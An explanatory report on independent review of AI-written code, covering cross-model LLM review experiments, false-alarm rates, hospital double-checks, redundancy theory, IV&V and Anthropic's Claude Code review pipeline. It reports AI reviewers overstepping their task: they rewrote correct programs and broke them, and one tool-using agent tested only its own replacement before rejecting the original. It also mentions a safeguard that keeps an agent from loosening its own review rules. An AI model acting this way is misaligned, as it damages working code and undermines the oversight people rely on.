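*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* provides data for testing the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming contest problems, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run code, and had to return a complete final program. Hidden tests were used to check whether the drafts and final programs were correct.

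| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts broken | Correct before | Correct after | Break-even share of wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 7% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 10% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 29% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 9% |

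About 28% of Codex's drafts were wrong, far above the rate at which either reviewer would break as many programs as it repaired, so both reviews helped. Only 9% of Claude's drafts were wrong, so Codex's review made them worse overall. Claude's review of its own drafts broke exactly as many programs as it repaired.

Some of the harm came from Claude's drafts being better than Codex's. If Codex had repaired and broken Claude's drafts at the same rates as its own, it would have repaired about 6 and broken about 8, a net loss of 1 or 2 programs. The actual net loss was 10, because Codex also repaired a smaller share of Claude's wrong drafts and broke a larger share of the right ones. Claude may already have removed the easier errors while writing. It took an average of 86 seconds per problem and Codex took 39, which could mean Claude checked its work more as it went.

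A developer who could choose which model wrote the solutions would have done best using Claude without a reviewer. Claude alone solved 91.4% of the problems at about $0.23 each, while Codex with Claude as its reviewer solved 89.7% at about $0.44 each.

Both gains and the loss were statistically significant, but the counts are small, especially the ten wrong drafts by Claude. The study covers one pair of models, and reviewers that could run the code might do better. At least one repair only changed formatting: Claude removed markup that had kept the test program from reading a Codex solution.

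### A reviewer weaker than the producer

The study's results fit earlier work by Olausson and colleagues, who found that the gain from having a model repair code depends on whether that model is stronger than the one that wrote it. The new experiment can't isolate the effect of the repairing model's strength, though, because the stronger model also wrote better drafts, which left less to repair.

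The results suggest that a weaker reviewer does its damage by breaking correct drafts. When reviewing Claude's drafts, Codex and Claude each fixed 3 of the 10 errors, but Codex broke 13 correct drafts and Claude broke 3. With only ten errors, the tie could be a coincidence, but a weaker reviewer may still notice real faults that the producer missed. Letting it comment without editing would keep that benefit and remove most of the risk.

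A false alarm can still make the work worse if the producer acts on it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review* (Farrag, 2026) cites research by Mao and colleagues in which agents damaged correct work after being told it was faulty. Kumaran and colleagues found that models give too much weight to disagreement, which is consistent with that result.

Better evidence can partly compensate for a weaker reviewer. Farrag also describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which six models reviewed a coding agent's patches. When the models received the official test results instead of unchecked evidence, five rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. Reviewers seldom have tests that reliable, and a team that did could use them to decide most cases without a reviewer.

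### When both rely on the same mistake

A producer and reviewer who are entirely different people or models can still make the same mistake if both rely on the same faulty source. If the specification for the cache wrongly states that user numbers are unique across the service, a careful reviewer will check the cache key against the specification and approve the key. Replacing the reviewer would not help here, though it could when models make correlated errors because they learned similar things.

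*Verifying AI-Written Code with Independent Checks* (2026) gives an example from a tool that converts web pages into text files. In earlier published examples, the converter and its verifier used the same search expression to find the end of an article. If that expression stopped too early, both would drop the last paragraph, and the verifier would report a perfect match. In an accompanying exercise, two programs read the same file and produce the same wrong result. Only an expected result written down before either program ran reveals the error.

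The same thing can happen with physical backups. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to its backup. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) recounts that the backup was identical, so it reached the same result and shut down milliseconds later. The rocket then broke up.

Tests can also be the shared source. Farrag examined the version of MBPP, a widely used set of programming problems, that *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* released. The test code defined its checks but never ran them, so all 533 programs in the "correct" group passed, and so did 252 programs with errors. When Farrag ran the checks, all the faulty programs failed, along with 26 of the supposedly correct ones. Testing one program with a known error would have exposed the problem, as long as the program could run.

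One MBPP problem has an error in its specification. It asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and gives 4 as the answer for 5, but 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The reference solution has a similar error: it returns 6 for an input of 7, although 6! is not divisible by 7. A producer and reviewer who both trusted the example would agree on a wrong program.

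An independent reviewer can still help here if someone takes its objections seriously. Farrag re-examined 135 programs that were supposed to be correct but that at least one AI reviewer had rejected. Searching for inputs that made them fail revealed 39 defects that earlier checks had missed. A reviewer had already named 29 of them, and a team that trusted its tests too much would have dismissed those 29 reports as false alarms.

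### False alarms when errors are rare

A reviewer that seldom rejects good work can still be wrong most of the times it objects, if nearly all the work it sees is good. With f as the false-alarm rate:

P(right | rejected) = (1 − w) × f ÷ ((1 − w) × f + w × recall)

Farrag's study makes it possible to put numbers into this. Six models from different companies reviewed short Python and Java programs, some correct and some containing one planted error. When the prompt asked them to explain each rejection and propose a fix, they rejected 99.2% of the faulty programs and 5.9% of the correct ones. The top two rows of the table are Farrag's projections for 100 programs, and the last row applies the same rates to a producer who makes few errors:

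| Faulty programs in 100 | Faulty programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | Share of rejections that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 12% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 35% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 85% |

The reviewer is equally good in all three rows. As the producer improves, the reviewer finds fewer real errors but raises about as many false alarms, and someone has to look into each one. Eventually a programmer may reasonably stop reading the reports and so miss the real errors the reviewer still finds.

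Farrag calculated the 5.9% after removing programs that turned out to be defective. Before that correction, the reviewers appeared to reject 16.0% of correct programs, and the share of false alarms in the middle row would have been 59%. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, the study that Farrag repeated, five older models rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct, compared with 20.3% for Farrag's six models under the original scoring.

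In both studies, models reported errors more often when asked for an explanation and a fix. In Farrag's corrected data, a prompt that asked only for a verdict produced false alarms on 3.7% of correct programs and missed almost no additional errors. If 10 programs in 100 are faulty, also asking for an explanation and a fix produces about two more false alarms, but it also gives the programmer about nine repairs that pass the tests. The better choice therefore depends on whether anyone will read the explanations.

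Reviewers differ much more in how often they raise false alarms than in how often they miss planted errors. In a study that Farrag cites, twelve models reviewed computer chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. If 10 of 100 designs were faulty, false alarms would make up about 16% of rejections for a reviewer that rejects 2% of correct designs, and about 85% for one that rejects 59%. A team choosing a reviewer for work that is mostly correct should therefore test it on correct examples as well as faulty ones.

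People also get worse at finding errors when errors are rare. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews research on searching for cancers in breast scans and weapons in luggage. Inspectors are more likely to miss a target the less often it appears. Some airports insert fake threats into the X-ray images to counteract this.

### When the reviewer rewrites the work

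In the study of Claude and Codex, the reviewer had to submit a final program even if it found nothing wrong, and its instructions included looking for inefficiencies. Both requirements encourage changes to working code. On one problem, Codex replaced Claude's correct solution, which used a sorted list, with one that used a different data structure and failed. On another, while reviewing its own work, Codex deleted a line that had protected the program in an unusual case. Claude's repairs more often kept the draft's structure and changed one faulty part, although the researchers read only selected cases and did not count how often either model rewrote a program.

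A reviewer that rewrites the work becomes a producer, and may then test only the rewrite. Farrag gave 300 of the programs to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, this time with GPT-6.2 Astra and permission to run code. The agent ran commands in 171 of the reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and then ran only the fix. It ran the original program in just one, and in the other two every attempt to run something failed.

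All 171 of those reviews ended in a rejection. The agent used its tools to confirm that its replacement worked, which doesn't show whether the original was faulty. The prompt had asked for a fix, so the agent was following instructions when it wrote one, but it didn't reproduce the fault on the old code. The agent caught all 157 faulty programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%). The six models without tools rejected an average of 8.8% of the same correct programs, though one of them, also from OpenAI, rejected 16.8%.

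When Farrag's six reviewers rejected programs that really were correct, 35 of their 121 proposed fixes (28.9%) failed the tests or did not run. Their fixes for faulty programs passed the tests 93.1% of the time. These figures show what would happen if a team applied every fix automatically:

- r = 0.992 × 0.931 = 92.4%
- b = 0.059 × 0.289 = 1.7%
- break-even error rate = 1.7 ÷ (1.7 + 92.4) = 1.8%

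Automatic fixes would therefore help a producer that gets 10 programs in 100 wrong but harm one that gets only 1 in 100 wrong. The break-even error rate is probably higher for real work, because real errors are harder to find than planted ones. In Shen and colleagues' study of patches written by agents, the best reviewer accepted 45% of the incorrect patches.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* suggests asking the reviewer to first decide whether to intervene, before it writes any code. A stricter rule would require the reviewer to name an input on which the original program fails, and someone else to run the program on it. If the program gives the right answer, it stays as it is. Neither study tested this rule, and it would not work for faults that are hard to trigger, such as those that depend on timing.

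### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have long had a second nurse confirm the drug, the dose and the patient before a patient receives certain drugs. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to identify errors.

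Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses carried one out for more than 93% of them. But only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by stating the dose before the colleague had worked it out. Westbrook and colleagues call this a *primed* check. They found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors for these doses. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher.

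For the other 1,577 doses, a double check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses, a statistically significant difference. Nurses may check more carefully when they ask for a check out of concern than when a rule requires one. Nurses who ask may also be more careful in general, and an observational study can't separate these explanations.

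The study included 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works, though it is often cited against double-checking. Earlier research does not settle the question either. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues as finding that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective against errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* more cautiously reports a systematic review as concluding that there is not enough evidence that two checks are better than one, and that most studies did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it.

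A record that a double check took place is weak evidence that it was done properly. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff preparing an opioid in a simulation carried out a median of one of the seven parts of the double check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could still have caught 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses had discussed the incorrect step without noticing the mistake. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons that checks are skipped or done badly.

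Other evidence favours double checks. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is 29% fewer errors, although the researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients. Westbrook and colleagues timed the average double check at 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If the older figures applied in their hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. That could be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose, but not for a mild painkiller. Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors* repeats the advice to keep following recommendations for independent double checks until better evidence is available.

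### Can a second check weaken the first?

The hospital studies mainly show second checks that add little. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a stronger claim in 2004, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that extra protection can make a system less safe. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan gave three reasons why more guards could mean less security:

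- *Common-mode error:* one cause defeats several protections at once. An extra guard might, for example, be working with the attackers.
- *Social shirking:* each person does less because someone else is there to do the job.
- *Overcompensation:* people who feel safer take bigger risks.

Sagan later gave an example of shirking in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*. In August 2007 an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed missiles that the crew believed were conventional. Nobody had double-checked the missiles, because everyone assumed someone else would. Downer offers the Challenger space shuttle as a possible case of overconfidence. NASA knew the shuttle's rubber seals were unreliable but was reassured that each had a backup.

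Norman (2004) notes in *With safety and security, more can be less* that more than 100 people reviewed the Genesis spacecraft without noticing switches that had apparently been installed upside down. He suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. But they may equally have missed the fault because it was hard to see in the documents they had, so a case like this can't show that fewer checks would have worked better.

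Cymek had people search images for rare targets, in a task modelled on breast screening. In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting the images after the other. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent significantly less time searching than the first, although they found about as many targets. Neither inspector reduced their effort when the marks were hidden from the second. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone.

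Earlier studies that Cymek reviews consistently found that the second checker is the one likely to slacken. In one, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In simulated inspections of metal parts and chemicals, knowing that someone would check afterwards did not make the first person less careful. The first check did suffer when two people monitored the same system at the same time. In one such experiment, pairs together checked no more of an automated system's decisions than one person alone.

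In code review, one person usually finishes before the other starts. For work done in that order, these results give little support to the fear that programmers will become careless because they expect a review. They more strongly support hiding the first reviewer's conclusions from the second. But the participants did short laboratory tasks, and a programmer who has relied on the same reviewer for a year might behave differently.

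Whether shirking outweighs the benefit of extra people depends on how strong it is. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan by changing one assumption in the model. Sagan's example starts with a guard who has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and takes 15 percentage points off everyone's chance for each guard added. Bunn instead reduced each guard's chance by 15% or 5% of its current value. If any one guard can stop the attack and they otherwise succeed or fail independently, the whole force has these chances:

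| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Minus 15% each time | Minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under all three assumptions. Beyond that, the model can support almost any conclusion, and Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on which version is realistic. More people can also make each person more effective. For example, guards who might run away if they expected to be outnumbered may stand and fight as part of a larger force. Bunn proposed measuring the effect in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. A software team could similarly plant errors and count how many each additional reviewer finds.

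In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode error could make the system less secure, and shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of common-mode error. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common-mode error. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they don't establish how often this happens in practice.

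Downer gives an example in which an extra part does harm without anyone shirking. An aircraft can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of losing the plane is about 2.8%, mostly from explosions. With four, the engines are almost certain not to all fail without an explosion, but twice as many can explode, so the chance of losing the plane rises to about 3.9%. An extra reviewer with permission to edit adds a similar risk, because that person or model can break a program that already works.

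## How do organisations put independent review into practice?

When a software fault could destroy a spacecraft or disable a submarine, the customer often has a second organisation check the developer's work. Engineers call this *independent verification and validation* (IV&V). Verification means checking that the software matches its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. IEEE (2025), a professional association of engineers, publishes the current edition of the standard for this work, IEEE 1012. The standard divides independence into three kinds, which the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a 1993 report on the Space Shuttle, explains in detail:

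| Kind of independence | What it requires | Cause of missed errors it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The reviewers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools | The producer's expectations, and faults in tools that both sides would otherwise share |
| Managerial | The reviewers belong to another organisation and decide for themselves what to examine and how | A stake in the work, such as a manager's wish to launch on time |
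| Financial | Someone outside the development programme controls the review budget | A stake in the work, because developers can't threaten the reviewers' funding |

None of the three guarantees that the reviewers know something the developers don't. The National Academies therefore also wanted reviewers who knew the system or had related experience. If separate tools were impractical, the reviewers were to test the shared tools, in case a fault in those tools hid errors from both teams.

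The US Navy's review of its Trident submarine software had all three kinds of independence, because one naval laboratory wrote the software and a separate one checked it. In *embedded* independent verification and validation (IV&V), the reviewers work alongside the developers, share their checklists and report to the same level of management. The National Academies warned that such a team may unconsciously approve a faulty group decision. An AI reviewer that takes its instructions from the agent whose code it checks is in a similar position.

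Air Force representatives told the committee that the further IV&V reviewers were from the daily work, the later their findings reached the developers. They also said IV&V had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and they thought developers worked more carefully when a capable team was checking them, rather than shirking as Sagan feared. They gave no figures to support this account.

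NASA established its independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme in 1993, following recommendations from the National Research Council and the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. According to SpaceNews, the programme's centre in West Virginia opened the next year, and its reviewers later found a flaw in software meant to restart a shuttle automatically after a power failure. The flaw could have impaired the shuttle's heat protection and ended the mission. This example comes from the centre's own documents and doesn't measure the programme's benefit. Measuring it would require comparing similar projects with and without IV&V, or at least counting the errors that the developers' own later tests would have missed.

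### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models for tasks such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve advised banks to subject these models to *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

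Incentives and competence match parts of the argument for an outsider. Good incentives mean the reviewer has no stake in approving the model, and competence is the argument's fifth premise. Influence doesn't help anyone find an error, but without it the bank could keep using a model after a reviewer finds a serious fault.

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still calls for reviewers with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. But it says the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. IV&V puts much more weight on who reports to whom. The new guidance also advises banks to consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same assumptions,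 data or methods, since one mistake could affect them all.

This guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced that regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. A separate OCC framework (2026) explains how bank examiners should evaluate "Super Intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI, and has a section on internal audit and independent challenge.

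### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the team can no longer read every line. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes what happens to a typical change:

1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent then reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. The author opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. Automated tests run again, and several agents look for bugs in parallel.
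3. Other agents, called verifiers, vote on each reported bug, and the system ranks the surviving reports by severity. A separate review looks for security problems. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether no one, one person or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always require a person.
5. The tests run once more on the latest version of the program with the change included. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can switch off or undo a change that causes trouble.

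The fresh context in step 1 removes the expectations the first agent built up while writing the code. Having several agents search in parallel gives more chances to find each bug, and the vote then removes false alarms. But the vote can't recover a bug that no searching agent reported, and it may discard a real one that the verifiers fail to recognise.

Review agents can also keep finding things to object to. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, notes that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) mentions another problem, a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

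According to paddo, the team also tests its reviewer on every past incident, and adopts a new prompt, tool or model only if it raises the reviewer's score. These tests measure how well the reviewer finds errors that caused past incidents, but not how often it raises false alarms.

In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends *property tests*, which depend less on the producer's idea of what might go wrong. A developer states a rule that must always hold, and a program generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. For the cache, the rule could be that no two users of the service share a key. Thousands of made-up tenants and users would probably expose the flaw in the key that simply joins the two numbers. But someone still has to describe the inputs, and an agent that treats user numbers as unique might have the program generate each number only once.

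Osmani also reports that a separate grader improved Claude's success at producing structured files by up to 10 points in internal tests, compared with a standard prompting loop. The grader used written criteria, so some of the gain may have come from the criteria rather than from having a separate grader.

People's role in approving changes is shrinking. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, March 2026) introduced a review product that left approval to people. By November, Anthropic was testing an approval agent as part of Claude Ship, a set of three agents that handle pull requests. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that a team's settings still determine what a change needs before it can merge.

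The guide also describes a command that opens a pull request, has Claude review it and then fixes the findings that Claude judges valid. If the same session wrote the code, it also decides which objections to accept. As a safeguard, the command won't commit changes to the files that contain the project's rules and review instructions. A developer has to commit those by hand, which makes it harder for an agent to loosen the standards for its own work.

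### More changes, fewer of them reverted

Wang says that from June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverted changes may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

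The lower share can't be credited to independent review alone. Changes went through tests, several reviews and a staged release, and no comparison group skipped only the independent review. Better models may also have written better code, and a larger number of small, safe changes would lower the share even if reviewers caught no more errors.

Reverts are also an imperfect measure of errors. The team sometimes corrects a fault with another change or switches off the affected feature, and neither necessarily counts as a revert. Wang's article came out in mid-October, so there had been less time to find faults in September's changes than in June's.

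Anthropic's figures from March have similar limits. After the company introduced its review agents, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. More comments don't necessarily mean more errors caught, and an engineer in a hurry may ignore a wrong finding without marking it. Neither figure measures how many bugs the agents missed.

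### Every reviewer is Claude

paddo's main objection is that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude, so the searching agents and the verifiers may share its blind spots and their votes may add little.

To support this, paddo had models redo real changes from a production codebase and ran the tests from the original fixes. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four of its runs, even at the highest effort setting, while Claude Sonnet included it in all 80 of its runs. On another change, no model passed. Because the models were writing code rather than reviewing it, the results show that models repeat mistakes but don't directly show that they overlook those mistakes in review.

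paddo's own review log is more relevant. For five weeks, OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Gemini reviewed changes after Claude, and Claude then checked their findings against the code. The log contains 51 such reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

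paddo lists several weaknesses in these numbers:

- Claude did its reviews at medium effort.
- Some changes received further edits between the two reviews, so Claude never had the chance to catch some of the bugs.
- One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found serious bugs.
- A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo checked only some of them.

The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, so the 51 reviews represent far fewer than 51 separate cases. The log also has no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found many of the same bugs, perhaps at higher effort. And since Claude decided which findings were real, it may have rejected some real ones that it couldn't recognise.

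Other developers follow the same practice. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026), who no longer reads code, recommends running quick checks first, then getting a review from a second model family and requiring evidence for every finding.

### Testing review agents on bugs that people found

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested whether AI could both write and review code with little or no human supervision. This was a different team from the one that tested reviewers on security flaws. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people had identified. In half of the changes, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the merge and the author fixed it. In the other half, the bug was found after the merge, and the researchers traced it to the change that introduced it.

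Each review agent received the project as it stood at the time, the change, and the change's description, but no hint that there was a bug. Three models then judged by majority vote whether any of the agent's findings matched the known bug. The main score is the share of bugs that appeared among an agent's five most important findings.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that emerged afterwards, for an average of 71.9%. A review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, averaged 47.7%.

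The 64.2% is good evidence that a second reviewer can help, because the projects' human reviewers had already missed those bugs. The agent found a smaller share of them than of the bugs people had caught, which is to be expected if errors that one reviewer misses tend to be harder for the next to find.

Yang and colleagues also calculated what people and the agent would find together. Human reviewers score 50% because the benchmark was built so that they had caught the bugs in exactly half of the tasks. The agent caught 64.2% of the other half, which brings the combined total to 82.1% (50% + 0.5 × 64.2%). That is 32 percentage points more than human reviewers find alone, and about 10 more than the agent finds alone. The true figures for both are probably lower, because the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody ever found. The score also doesn't account for false alarms, and Claude Opus 5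 reported about six findings per review.

The benchmark also provides a test of paddo's advice to add a different model. Yang and colleagues had an agent combine several separate reviews into one. The table compares this with a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol, and with a single review after a prompt that encouraged it to report more findings:

| Set-up | Bugs found before merge | Bugs found after merge | Average cost |
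|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| One review, broader prompt | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |
| Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews by different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
| Five reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |

Using three different models worked no better than using one model three times, and a broader prompt achieved more than either at about a quarter of the cost. Different models could still help, because the agent that combined the findings had to decide which to keep and may have dropped bugs that only one model had noticed. In paddo's set-up, by contrast, Claude checked each of the second model's findings against the code. The broader prompt made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5, which already reported more findings than the other models.

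### Where people still help most

The agents did worse on 800 further changes from two internal repositories at a large company, with scores up to 25.5% lower. These repositories contained more than 100,000 source files on average, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of their bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowing the project, reading other files or running the program. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Training may explain some of the remainder, since the models could have learned about public projects and their later fixes but had never seen the company's code.

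Across six leading models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and reported something about that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Only about 8% of their actions involved running code. Like the models that judged programs with favourable comments, they sometimes trusted what the author had written. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because the author had described what it was supposed to do in both the change's description and a code comment.

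Larger changes, changes that mixed several kinds of file, and bug fixes were harder to review. The agents' odds of finding a new bug in a bug fix were about half their odds for a change that added a feature, after allowing for size and other differences. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agents concentrate on whether the fix works and less on what else it might break. A team that uses an agent to verify a fix should therefore ask it separately to look for new faults.

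Human reviewers were relatively better at noticing maintainability problems, such as working code that will be hard to change later, while agents were relatively better at finding severe bugs and faults that make a program unreliable. This comparison is based on which bugs reviewers had raised in the past, not on a test in which people and agents reviewed the same changes under the same conditions. People may also have an advantage on internal code, where a reviewer often needs to know how the company uses the program.

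Yang and colleagues conclude that AI can review changes without human supervision only if the changes are narrow and their consequences small. For anything more serious, they recommend that an accountable person make the final decision. The Claude Code team's risk tiers follow a similar principle, but both approaches depend on recognising which changes are risky, and a change's size is a poor guide to its risk. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. Its review agent caught the problem, and the engineer said afterwards they would have missed it. The faulty cache key could also be a one-line change.
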